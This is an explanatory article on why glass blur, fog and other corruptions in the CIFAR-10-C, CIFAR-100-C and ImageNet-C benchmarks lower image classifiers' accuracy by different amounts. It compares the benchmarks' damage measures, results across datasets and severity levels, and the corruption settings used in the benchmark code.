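# Why glass blur, fog and some other image corruptions harm image classifiers more than the rest

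## The corruption benchmarks and how damage is measured

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Developers usually test it on clean photographs much like the ones it trained on. But cameras in ordinary use also produce grainy pictures in poor light, smeared ones when the camera moves, and pale ones in fog. Researchers call such a change to an image a corruption if it does not depend on the model being tested and is meant to leave the object recognisable. An adversarial perturbation differs because an attacker computes it to make a particular model fail.

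Some corruptions reduce classifiers' accuracy much more than others. Glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, is among the most damaging on both small and large images. Fog does little harm on small images except at its strongest setting, but considerably more on large ones. Most of the evidence comes from three collections of photographs and one standard set of corruptions, and part of the apparent pattern depends on how one measures the damage.

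### The three datasets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels. According to Krizhevsky, who created both datasets with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so it has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000 and requires finer distinctions. For example, maple, oak, palm, pine and willow are separate classes.

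ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Researchers commonly scale and crop its full-sized photographs to 224 by 224 pixels before feeding them to a network, which is still 49 times as many pixels as in a CIFAR image. The benchmark tests use ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

The difference in size matters because a smear four pixels wide covers an eighth of the width of a CIFAR image but less than a fiftieth of the width of an ImageNet crop. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned that results on corrupted 32-by-32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones, though they did so in one sentence, without figures. The warning appears in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early draft of the work that set the standard.

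### Fifteen corruptions, five levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created the ImageNet-C benchmark in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions, sorted them into four groups, and applied them to the ImageNet validation images.

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete particles; and impulse noise, a scatter of wrongly coloured pixels such as bit errors produce.
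- Blur: defocus blur, from a lens out of focus; glass blur; motion blur, from a camera moving quickly; and zoom blur, from a camera moving rapidly towards the object.
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast; elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions; pixelation; and the artefacts of JPEG compression.

The groups are based mostly on a corruption's source rather than its effect on the pixels, so fog counts as weather and contrast as digital, although both reduce the differences between light and dark.

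Each corruption comes at five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Level 3 of one corruption is not equivalent to level 3 of another. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced random variation within a level where they could. For example, every image has its own fog cloud. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same kinds of corruption to the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

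The benchmark is meant for networks trained on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does so to declare it, because a network fitted to them would look more robust than it is. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. rbalestr-lab's *CIFAR-10-C* page describes a packaged dataset that combines these four with the original 15, for a total of 950,000 images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, also report CIFAR-10 results for 15 corruptions, but they include speckle noise and Gaussian blur and leave out Gaussian noise and frost. Averages over "the 15 corruptions" therefore don't always cover the same ones.

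### Measures of damage

Clean accuracy is the share of uncorrupted test images that a model classifies correctly, and clean error is the rest. Write $E_{\text{clean}}$ for the clean error and $E_{s,c}$ for the error under corruption $c$ at severity level $s$. The accuracy drop is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy under the corruption, in percentage points. Averaged over the five levels, it comes to

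$$\text{Drop}_c = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c} \; - \; E_{\text{clean}}.$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose a different headline measure. They wanted a single score per model, averaged over all the corruptions, and they noted that some corruptions are harder than others; fog, in their example, obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does. So they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The result is the corruption error (CE):

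$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Researchers usually print it multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption and a lower figure is better. The mean over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A second measure, relative corruption error, compares the two models' losses instead of their total errors, by first subtracting from each model its own clean error:

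$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

The usual reference model on ImageNet is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with a clean error of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 89 on glass blur and 66 on fog. These scores can be converted to ordinary error rates using AlexNet's own, which Hendrycks and Dietterich give in an appendix as 82.6% on glass blur and 81.9% on fog, averaged over the five severity levels. ResNet-50 therefore misclassifies about 0.89 × 82.6 = 73.5% of glass-blurred images and 0.66 × 81.9 = 54.1% of foggy ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) supports the first figure, reporting a raw error of 73% for ResNet-50 on glass blur. Compared with clean images, accuracy drops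 by about 50 points on glass blur and 30 on fog.

Dividing by AlexNet's error barely distorts the comparison between glass blur and fog, because AlexNet's error rates on the two are almost equal. How hard a corruption is depends on the network as well as the image. On ImageNet, the gap between glass blur and fog hardly existed in 2012 and grew as networks improved. The later VGG-11 scores 99 on glass blur and 84 on fog, and the deeper VGG-19 scores 98 and 75. By ResNet-50, errors had fallen from AlexNet's level by a third on fog but only a ninth on glass blur.

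The division is misleading for other pairs. The table below applies the same conversion to three more corruptions. Published corruption errors are whole numbers, so the converted errors and drops may be off by nearly half a point.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 accuracy drop (points) | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 73.5 | 49.6 | 126 |
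| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 60.6 | 36.7 | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 54.9 | 31.0 | 146 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54.1 | 30.2 | 79 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 46.7 | 22.8 | 132 |

Reduced contrast lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 14 points more than JPEG compression does, yet its corruption error is lower, 71 against 77. Elastic transformation and fog do practically the same damage, but their corruption errors are 85 and 66. AlexNet is the extreme case, because it scores 100 on every corruption although its error rate runs from 56.5% under brightness changes to 92.3% under impulse noise. Dividing by AlexNet's error removes a corruption's intrinsic difficulty from the score, as intended, so the score measures how far a model has improved on AlexNet. This limitation is more severe for relative corruption error. Elastic transformation has the highest relative score in the table because AlexNet lost only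 21 points of accuracy to it, not because ResNet-50 lost an unusual number.

The measures do answer the question that Hendrycks and Dietterich put, which was whether better classifiers had become more robust. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, well below AlexNet's 100, but a relative mCE of 105. It makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because it makes fewer mistakes on all images. (An mCE of 76.7 is also not an error rate of 76.7%. Converted corruption by corruption, ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C is about 61%.)

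The choice of denominator is also a convention. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, which would make the corruption error equal to the average error rate. Practice varies on the CIFAR datasets. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports undivided CIFAR errors and uses AlexNet as the baseline only for ImageNet-C, while Yin and colleagues divide their CIFAR-10 errors by those of their own normally trained network. Corruption errors from two papers are comparable only if both used the same baseline.

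The accuracy drop is therefore the better measure for comparing one corruption with another. Drops on different datasets are safer to compare by rank than by size, because the largest possible drop depends on the dataset and the model's clean accuracy. A CIFAR-10 model with 96% clean accuracy can lose 86 points before it is guessing among ten classes, while an ImageNet model that starts at 76% has only 76 points to lose. Averaging over the five severity levels also loses information, since a corruption that is harmless at four levels and very harmful at the fifth can have the same average as one that does steady harm at all five.

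The file format also affects raw errors on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every image has a little JPEG damage on top of its corruption. Some researchers instead run the corruption programs themselves and pass the result straight to the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested the ImageNet network Inception v3 both ways. Accuracy was considerably lower on the distributed files, by about seven points on glass blur and on fog. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, a version of the network trained on noisy images scored 57% without the compression and 10% with it, although a person can barely see the difference between the two sets of pictures. The CIFAR-10-C files don't have this extra compression.

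Hendrycks recommends using the distributed files so that everyone tests on identical images, but some researchers don't. Yin and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on images without the extra compression, and it classified 42% of glass-blurred images correctly. The ResNet-50 in the table above classified roughly 26% correctly, though the two models had nearly the same accuracy on clean images. Judging by the Inception v3 results, compression alone probably does not explain such a large gap. Accuracy was much lower on glass blur than on fog in both tests, so the order of these two corruptions stayed the same even though the figures changed.

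### Spatial frequency and filters

We can rank the corruptions by error rate, but that doesn't show how each one changes an image. Researchers usually describe those changes in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. In a photograph of a tree against the sky, the broad, gradual change from bright sky to dark crown is low-frequency, while the edges of the leaves and the grain of the bark are high-frequency.

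A row of eight pixels can show the idea, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 changes at every pixel, so it has the highest possible frequency. The row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 changes only once and is mostly low-frequency. If both rows continue in the same way beyond their ends, replacing each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's turns the alternating row into a uniform grey of 0.5. The other row becomes 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1, 1, which is the same dark-to-light step with a softer edge.

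This averaging is a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and suppresses high ones. Gaussian blur does the same in two dimensions, giving less weight to more distant neighbours. Subtracting the filtered row from the original does the opposite, so it is a high-pass filter. The alternating row keeps its pattern, now alternating between −0.5 and 0.5. The step row becomes −0.25 and 0.25 on either side of the edge and zero everywhere else. This preserves the boundary, but away from the boundary it removes the information about which side was dark and which was light.

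Research on classifiers generally uses a sharper version of these filters. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of regular wave patterns, each with its own frequency, direction and strength. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter transforms the image, arranges the wave strengths on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the middle, sets everything outside a central square to zero, and transforms the result back into an image. Their high-pass filter does the same with the highest frequencies in the middle. A wider square keeps more of the image.

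The energy of a wave is its squared strength. Most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies, which represent slow variation across the image, because neighbouring pixels in a sky, a wall or an animal's flank are nearly alike. Yin and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged the spectra of the CIFAR-10 test images. They therefore call a corruption "high-frequency" or "low-frequency" relative to the spectrum of natural images. Gaussian noise adds the same energy at every frequency, but it counts as a high-frequency corruption because natural images have the least energy at high frequencies.

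## Which corruptions do most damage on each dataset

In Yin and colleagues' tests of normally trained networks, glass blur is the second most damaging corruption on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Fog lowers accuracy by three times as many percentage points on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but most other corruptions do more damage than fog on both datasets.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 network was a Wide ResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the usual number of features in each. The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50. Both were trained only on clean photographs, flipped and cropped at random. The table gives their percentage accuracy, averaged over the five severity levels, and the accuracy drop in percentage points.

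| Corruption | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 drop | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 96.3 | – | 76.2 | – |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 42.0 | 42.1 | 34.1 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 39.5 | 41.9 | 34.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 28.5 | 42.9 | 33.3 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 25.9 | – | – |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 23.1 | 58.3 | 18.0 |
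| JPEG | 80.1 | 16.2 | 66.3 | 9.9 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 15.8 | 36.6 | 39.6 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 15.5 | – | – |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 14.0 | 44.5 | 31.7 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 11.7 | 50.2 | 26.0 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 11.2 | – | – |
| Elastic | 86.0 | 10.3 | 56.4 | 19.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 6.3 | 57.2 | 19.1 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 1.3 | 69.8 | 6.5 |
| Gaussian noise | – | – | 44.9 | 31.3 |

Software problems kept motion blur, snow and frost out of the ImageNet results.

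Leaving Gaussian noise out of the CIFAR-10 results can change which corruption ranks worst. *PRIME* (2021), a paper on a data augmentation method, also reports results for a normally trained ResNet-18 on all 15 corruptions. On CIFAR-10, that network does worst on Gaussian noise, with 45.1% accuracy, followed by glass blur at 53.3% and impulse noise at 54.9%. In two other studies, glass blur lowers accuracy most. Ford and colleagues, who also left out Gaussian noise, trained another Wide ResNet-28-10 and measured 51.1% accuracy on glass blur and 53.3% on impulse noise. Patel, Kaphle and colleagues (2026), in *ODF-Net*, trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on clean images, three times each. Both are weaker networks, with about 86% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, but their average accuracy is also lowest on glass blur, at 52.3% and 50.4%.

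The middle of the ranking is less reliable. The two Wide ResNet-28-10 networks have the same design and nearly equal accuracy on fog, but one scores 82.3% under reduced contrast and the other 92.2%. Results also vary between identical training runs. Patel and colleagues found a standard deviation of about three points on glass blur across the three runs of each network. A gap of a few points between two corruptions therefore means little unless it appears in several networks.

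Of the eleven corruptions in both columns of the table, glass blur is the second most damaging on each dataset and brightness is the least. Zoom blur rises from sixth on CIFAR-10 to first on ImageNet, while JPEG compression falls from fifth to tenth. Zoom blur's first place is doubtful, and glass blur's position near the top is better supported. Ford and colleagues also tested their Inception v3 on images without the extra JPEG compression, and it scored higher on zoom blur (31.6%) than on glass blur (26.4%).

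### Accuracy drops and error ratios

Glass blur lowers accuracy by similar amounts on the two datasets, 39.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 34.4 on ImageNet. But the relative increase in error is much larger on CIFAR-10, where the network misclassifies 3.7% of clean images and 43.2% of glass-blurred ones, 11.6 times as many. The ImageNet network's error rises from 23.8% to 58.1%, a factor of 2.4.

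Fog is more harmful on ImageNet by accuracy drop but more harmful on CIFAR-10 by error ratio. It lowers accuracy by 19.1 points on ImageNet and 6.3 on CIFAR-10, and it multiplies errors by 1.8 on ImageNet and 2.7 on CIFAR-10.

The ratio depends heavily on how few mistakes a network makes on clean images. A network with a clean error of 23.8% would make only 4.2 times as many errors if it got every image wrong. The CIFAR-10 network would make about 24 times as many if it guessed at random among the ten classes. All eleven shared corruptions have a higher ratio on CIFAR-10, including those, such as contrast and zoom blur, that lower accuracy by more than twice as many points on ImageNet. The ratio is useful for estimating how much more often a deployed system will fail. Between datasets, however, it mostly reflects the difference in clean error, so the comparisons below use drops in accuracy.

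### Damage by severity level

Averaged over all 15 corruptions, damage grows fairly evenly with severity. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 in *PRIME* is 95.0% accurate on clean images, 87.4% at severity level 1, 75.7% at level 3 and 56.7% at level 5. Glass blur and fog depart from this pattern in opposite directions.

Yin and colleagues plot accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each level of fog. The appendix of *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) has results for a normally trained ResNet-26 at each level of glass blur, along with a second fog curve. Ford and colleagues report results for Inception v3 on ImageNet with fog and contrast, without the extra compression. All figures in the table are accuracies in per cent.

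| Corruption and dataset | Network | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-26 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 71.9 |
| Glass blur, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-26 | 91.1 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 48.3 |
| Fog, ImageNet | Inception v3 | 75.9 | 67.3 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 58.1 | 51.0 |
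| Contrast, ImageNet | Inception v3 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 63.4 | 53.9 | 30.7 | 9.7 |

On CIFAR-10, fog does little damage until the highest severity level. The Wide ResNet loses 0.2 points at level 1, 5.5 at level 4 and 22.0 at level 5. Level 5 accounts for 70% of fog's average damage.

Glass blur does most of its damage at level 1, where the ResNet-26 loses 35 points of accuracy. It loses only eight more by level 5, and does slightly better at level 3 than at level 1. At level 1 the network misclassifies 44.0% of glass-blurred images, twice its error on the next worst corruption, Gaussian noise (21.7%). By level 5, impulse noise (56.1%) and pixelation (55.8%) have both overtaken glass blur (51.7%). Glass blur's high average error on CIFAR-10 therefore comes largely from the milder levels, where most other corruptions do little damage.

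Fog does substantial damage on ImageNet even at low severity. Inception v3 loses 8.6 points at level 1, more than the CIFAR-10 networks lose at level 4, and the loss grows to 24.9 points at level 5. Contrast does slightly less damage than fog at level 1 but far more at level 5. Accuracy under contrast collapses over the last two levels, so the average loss understates the damage at high severity.

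Glass blur on ImageNet also does more harm at each higher severity level, at least to a network trained with AugMix, a method that blends several randomly altered copies of each training image. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) reports that network's error rates as 39%, 50%, 74%, 78% and 84% for levels 1 to 5, with the largest jump between levels 2 and 3. A normally trained network would probably do worse, since AugMix training raises a ResNet-50's average accuracy on glass blur from 26.8% to 34.9% in *PRIME*. Even so, the early levels are clearly milder relative to the later ones than on CIFAR-10.

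At level 5, the most severe, accuracy can differ as much between networks as between corruptions. The paper on test-time training also includes a ResNet-18 that classifies 68.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly. At this level it scores 15.3% on fog, 6.6% on glass blur, and at most 2.0% on each of the three kinds of noise. Its accuracy falls 54 points on fog, while that of Inception v3 falls 33 points on the same level of fog in the distributed, compressed files.

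### CIFAR-100 and the number of classes

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 varies the number of classes while keeping the image size fixed. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) describes CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C as built the same way, with the same 19 corruptions applied to each test set. The severity settings are therefore very likely the same, although that description doesn't list their values. Even if they are, the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class and contains different objects.

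Average error on corrupted images roughly doubles from CIFAR-10-C to CIFAR-100-C. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues gave averages of 28.4% and 54.3% under standard training. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports results for six network designs on both datasets, and each one's average accuracy is 22 to 29 points lower on CIFAR-100-C. The most accurate, a Wide ResNet-28-10, falls from 78.4% to 53.0%.

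Most of that difference comes from having to choose among 100 classes, which also causes more mistakes on clean images. *PRIME* reports that its ResNet-18 has an average error on corrupted images of 26.0% on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% on CIFAR-100, an increase of 22 points. Clean error rises from 5.0% to 23.3%, which accounts for 18 of those points. The average drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images grows by only about four points, from 21.0 to 24.8.

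The next table breaks these results down by corruption. It also includes ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the full ImageNet. The network is a normally trained ResNet-18 in the first three columns and a ResNet-50 in the last. Each cell gives the average accuracy, with the drop in brackets.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 95.0 | 76.7 | 88.0 | 76.1 |
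| Gaussian noise | 45.1 (49.9) | 25.3 (51.4) | 30.9 (57.1) | 29.3 (46.8) |
| Shot noise | 58.7 (36.3) | 33.7 (43.0) | 29.0 (59.0) | 27.0 (49.1) |
| Impulse noise | 54.9 (40.1) | 26.6 (50.1) | 22.0 (66.0) | 23.8 (52.3) |
| Defocus blur | 83.2 (11.8) | 60.8 (15.9) | 45.6 (42.4) | 38.8 (37.3) |
| Glass blur | 53.3 (41.7) | 47.1 (29.6) | 44.6 (43.4) | 26.8 (49.3) |
| Motion blur | 76.9 (18.1) | 55.5 (21.2) | 50.4 (37.6) | 38.7 (37.4) |
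| Zoom blur | 79.1 (15.9) | 57.6 (19.1) | 53.9 (34.1) | 36.2 (39.9) |
| Snow | 83.1 (11.9) | 60.8 (15.9) | 43.8 (44.2) | 32.5 (43.6) |
| Frost | 79.3 (15.7) | 56.2 (20.5) | 46.2 (41.8) | 38.1 (38.0) |
| Fog | 89.0 (6.0) | 62.5 (14.2) | 50.5 (37.5) | 45.4 (30.7) |
| Brightness | 93.6 (1.4) | 72.2 (4.5) | 78.6 (9.4) | 68.0 (8.1) |
| Contrast | 76.3 (18.7) | 53.2 (23.5) | 42.9 (45.1) | 39.0 (37.1) |
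| Elastic | 83.9 (11.1) | 63.4 (13.3) | 68.8 (19.2) | 45.3 (30.8) |
| Pixelation | 75.1 (19.9) | 50.1 (26.6) | 68.0 (20.0) | 44.8 (31.3) |
| JPEG | 77.9 (17.1) | 52.7 (24.0) | 70.6 (17.4) | 53.4 (22.7) |

The drop in accuracy is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 for every corruption except glass blur, where it shrinks from 41.7 to 29.6 points. Glass blur goes from second most damaging to fourth, behind the three kinds of noise. Fog's drop more than doubles, from 6.0 to 14.2 points. Under fog, the network keeps 94% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 81% on CIFAR-100, so the finer distinctions between CIFAR-100's classes seem easier to lose in fog.

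Patel and colleagues found changes in the same directions. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the glass blur drop shrinks from 34.0 to 27.4 points for their ResNet-18 and from 35.9 to 24.6 for their ResNet-50, while the fog drop grows from 10.7 to 13.2 and from 10.8 to 16.1. The directions are thus fairly secure, but the size of the glass blur change is not, because their ResNet-50 runs on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of six points on that corruption. Oddly, AugMix training in *PRIME* raises accuracy on glass blur by 26 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.2 on CIFAR-100. The normally trained CIFAR-100 network may have been unusually good on glass blur.

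Fog lowers accuracy much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR, and the number of classes cannot explain most of the difference. ImageNet-100 has as many classes as CIFAR-100, and the ResNet-18 classifies its clean images more accurately, yet fog lowers accuracy by 37.5 points on ImageNet-100 and only 14.2 on CIFAR-100. The drop is no larger with the full 1,000 classes (30.7 points, although for a different network). The remaining possible explanations are the larger images, the photographs themselves and the severity settings, which may not be equally harsh for both image sizes.

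The order of the corruptions also seems to depend more on image size than on the number of classes. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The drops in the table give a rank correlation of 0.97 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same image size but different numbers of classes. It is 0.63 between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have the same number of classes but different image sizes, and 0.70 between CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich's early warning against predicting from small images to large ones is therefore only partly right for the order of the corruptions. A researcher with only the CIFAR-10 column would correctly expect noise and glass blur to be worst on ImageNet and brightness to be mildest, but would badly underestimate snow and overestimate pixelation and JPEG compression. The sizes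 of the drops carry over less well than the order, and fog is a clear example.

### How harmful fog is

Fog often lowers accuracy a lot, but it is rarely among the worst corruptions. On CIFAR-10, it is the second mildest of 15 for both Yin and colleagues' network and the ResNet-18 in *PRIME*. Even at the highest severity, the ResNet-26 does worse on seven other corruptions.

On ImageNet, fog does substantial damage at every severity level. It lowers accuracy by an average of 19 points in Yin and colleagues' test and 31 in *PRIME*, whose ImageNet figures agree closely with those for the distributed files. Other corruptions are also more harmful on ImageNet, so fog's rank hardly changes. It is the ninth most harmful of 12 corruptions in Yin and colleagues' test and the thirteenth of 15 in *PRIME*, practically tied with elastic transformation. Glass blur lowers accuracy by 15 to 19 points more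 than fog does. Fog's highest rank in any of these averages is seventh of 15, for Patel and colleagues' ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

Relative to blur, fog harmed AlexNet more than it harms the newer ResNet-50 in *PRIME*. AlexNet's error on fog was 81.9%, about as high as on any kind of blur. *VITA* (2022) reprints errors of 82.0% for defocus blur, 79.8% for zoom blur and 78.6% for motion blur. The ResNet-50's error is at least six percentage points higher on each of those three blurs than on fog.

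## How severity levels are set and why they are not comparable

Fog does more damage on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 partly because ImageNet-C has stronger fog. Each severity level selects constants from a short list in the corruption code, which has different lists for small and large images. The designers picked the values by hand, and no formula connects one list to another, so a level has a definite meaning only for one corruption at one image size.

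### The constants in the code

The machine-learning software package YAMLE includes image-corruption code adapted from Hendrycks and Dietterich's original. The table gives YAMLE's constants for four corruptions. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and widths and distances are in pixels.

| Constant | Images | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog: amplitude | CIFAR | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
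| | ImageNet | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Contrast: gain | CIFAR | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| | ImageNet | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | CIFAR | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Glass blur: smoothing width | CIFAR | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| | ImageNet | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
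| Glass blur: largest displacement | CIFAR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | ImageNet | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Glass blur: passes | CIFAR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | ImageNet | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Fog's amplitude is the height of the cloud pattern that the program adds before rescaling the image. A second constant, not shown, controls the cloud's roughness. Contrast gain is the factor by which a corruption multiplies brightness differences in the original image, so a lower gain is harsher. In glass blur, a pass is one sweep across the image that swaps pixels with nearby ones.

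The strongest CIFAR fog has the same amplitude as the weakest ImageNet fog, 1.5. At that amplitude, fog reduces accuracy at least as much on CIFAR's small images as on ImageNet's larger ones. Yin and colleagues' Wide ResNet loses 22 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Ford and colleagues' Inception v3 loses 8.6 on ImageNet. Those are different networks, but the loss is also larger on CIFAR-10 when the classifiers share an image encoder. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) built classifiers for both datasets on CLIP, an encoder OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. The strongest CIFAR-10 fog lowers accuracy from 95% to 74%, and the weakest ImageNet fog lowers it from 70% to 56%.

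Fog's low rank on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on its settings. With ImageNet's amplitudes, CIFAR-10 fog at level 1 would be about as strong as it now is at level 5. The Wide ResNet would then lose an average of about 22 points or more, and fog would move from second mildest of the 15 corruptions to at least seventh most harmful, if the other corruptions kept their settings.

Contrast and noise are also stronger on ImageNet, though their ranges overlap with CIFAR's. Levels 3 and 4 of CIFAR contrast have the same gains as levels 1 and 2 on ImageNet. The strongest CIFAR noise is weaker than level 2 on ImageNet. Stronger noise is reasonable on larger images because a network can average over more pixels per object. But the designers did not scale every corruption in the same way. For 64-pixel images, YAMLE uses fog amplitudes from 0.4 to 2.0, between those for CIFAR and ImageNet, and the same contrast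 gains as for ImageNet.

A weaker JPEG compression setting can do more damage on one dataset than a stronger setting does on another. Severity is set by JPEG quality, with lower values giving harsher compression. Quality runs from 80 down to 40 on CIFAR and from 25 down to 7 on ImageNet, so even the strongest CIFAR compression is lighter than the weakest on ImageNet. Yet in Yin and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression lowers accuracy by 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. JPEG works on blocks of eight by eight pixels, each spanning a quarter of the width of a CIFAR image.

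### Levels that do not rise steadily

The constants for glass blur on CIFAR do not all increase with severity. The smoothing width falls from 0.4 at level 3 to 0.25 at level 4, while the number of passes doubles. Levels 1 and 2 are nearly the same corruption because their widths, 0.05 and 0.25, smooth almost nothing.

Differences in pixel swapping and smoothing explain the odd glass blur accuracy figures for the ResNet-26 in the paper on test-time training. The model scores between 56% and 58% at the three levels with one pass of pixel swapping, and about 48% at the two levels with two passes. Within each group, accuracy is slightly higher where the smoothing is wider. Most of the accuracy loss from glass blur on CIFAR appears at level 1 because that level already includes a full pass of swapping.

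ImageNet's glass blur moves pixels by up to four positions, compared with one for CIFAR, so it is stronger when measured in pixels. It is weaker relative to image size, because four pixels are 1.8% of the width of an ImageNet crop, while one pixel is 3.1% of the width of a CIFAR image.

ImageNet's glass blur also has an irregular scale. The number of passes goes from two to one, then to three, then back to two. The increase from one to three comes between levels 2 and 3, where the error of the AugMix-trained network in the previous section rises from 50% to 74%.

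Some neighbouring levels barely differ. ImageNet fog has an amplitude of 2.5 at both level 3 and level 4. Level 4 only has a rougher cloud, and Inception v3's accuracy is just 1.4 points lower there. Motion blur on CIFAR has the same width at levels 3 and 4, and Zhang and colleagues measured 79% accuracy at both. By contrast, the gain of ImageNet's contrast corruption halves at each of the last two levels, and accuracy drops sharply at those levels.

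### Measuring the change in the image

Since the constants have different units, researchers compare corruptions by measuring how far each one moves an image from the original. The simplest measure in common use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a lower figure means a larger change. A drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error.

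PSNR can also be used to check the constants in YAMLE's adapted code. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 has a mean squared error of 0.01, which is 20 dB. For the five CIFAR levels, the constants imply 28.0, 24.4, 21.9, 20.9 and 20.0 dB. Zhang and colleagues measured 28.1, 24.6, 22.1, 21.2 and 20.3 dB on the published CIFAR-10-C files. The measured values are expected to be slightly higher because the program cuts off values below black or above white, which reduces the error. The fog figures also fit, since images with a fog amplitude of 1.5 measure 15.1 dB on CIFAR-10 and 14.4 dB on ImageNet.

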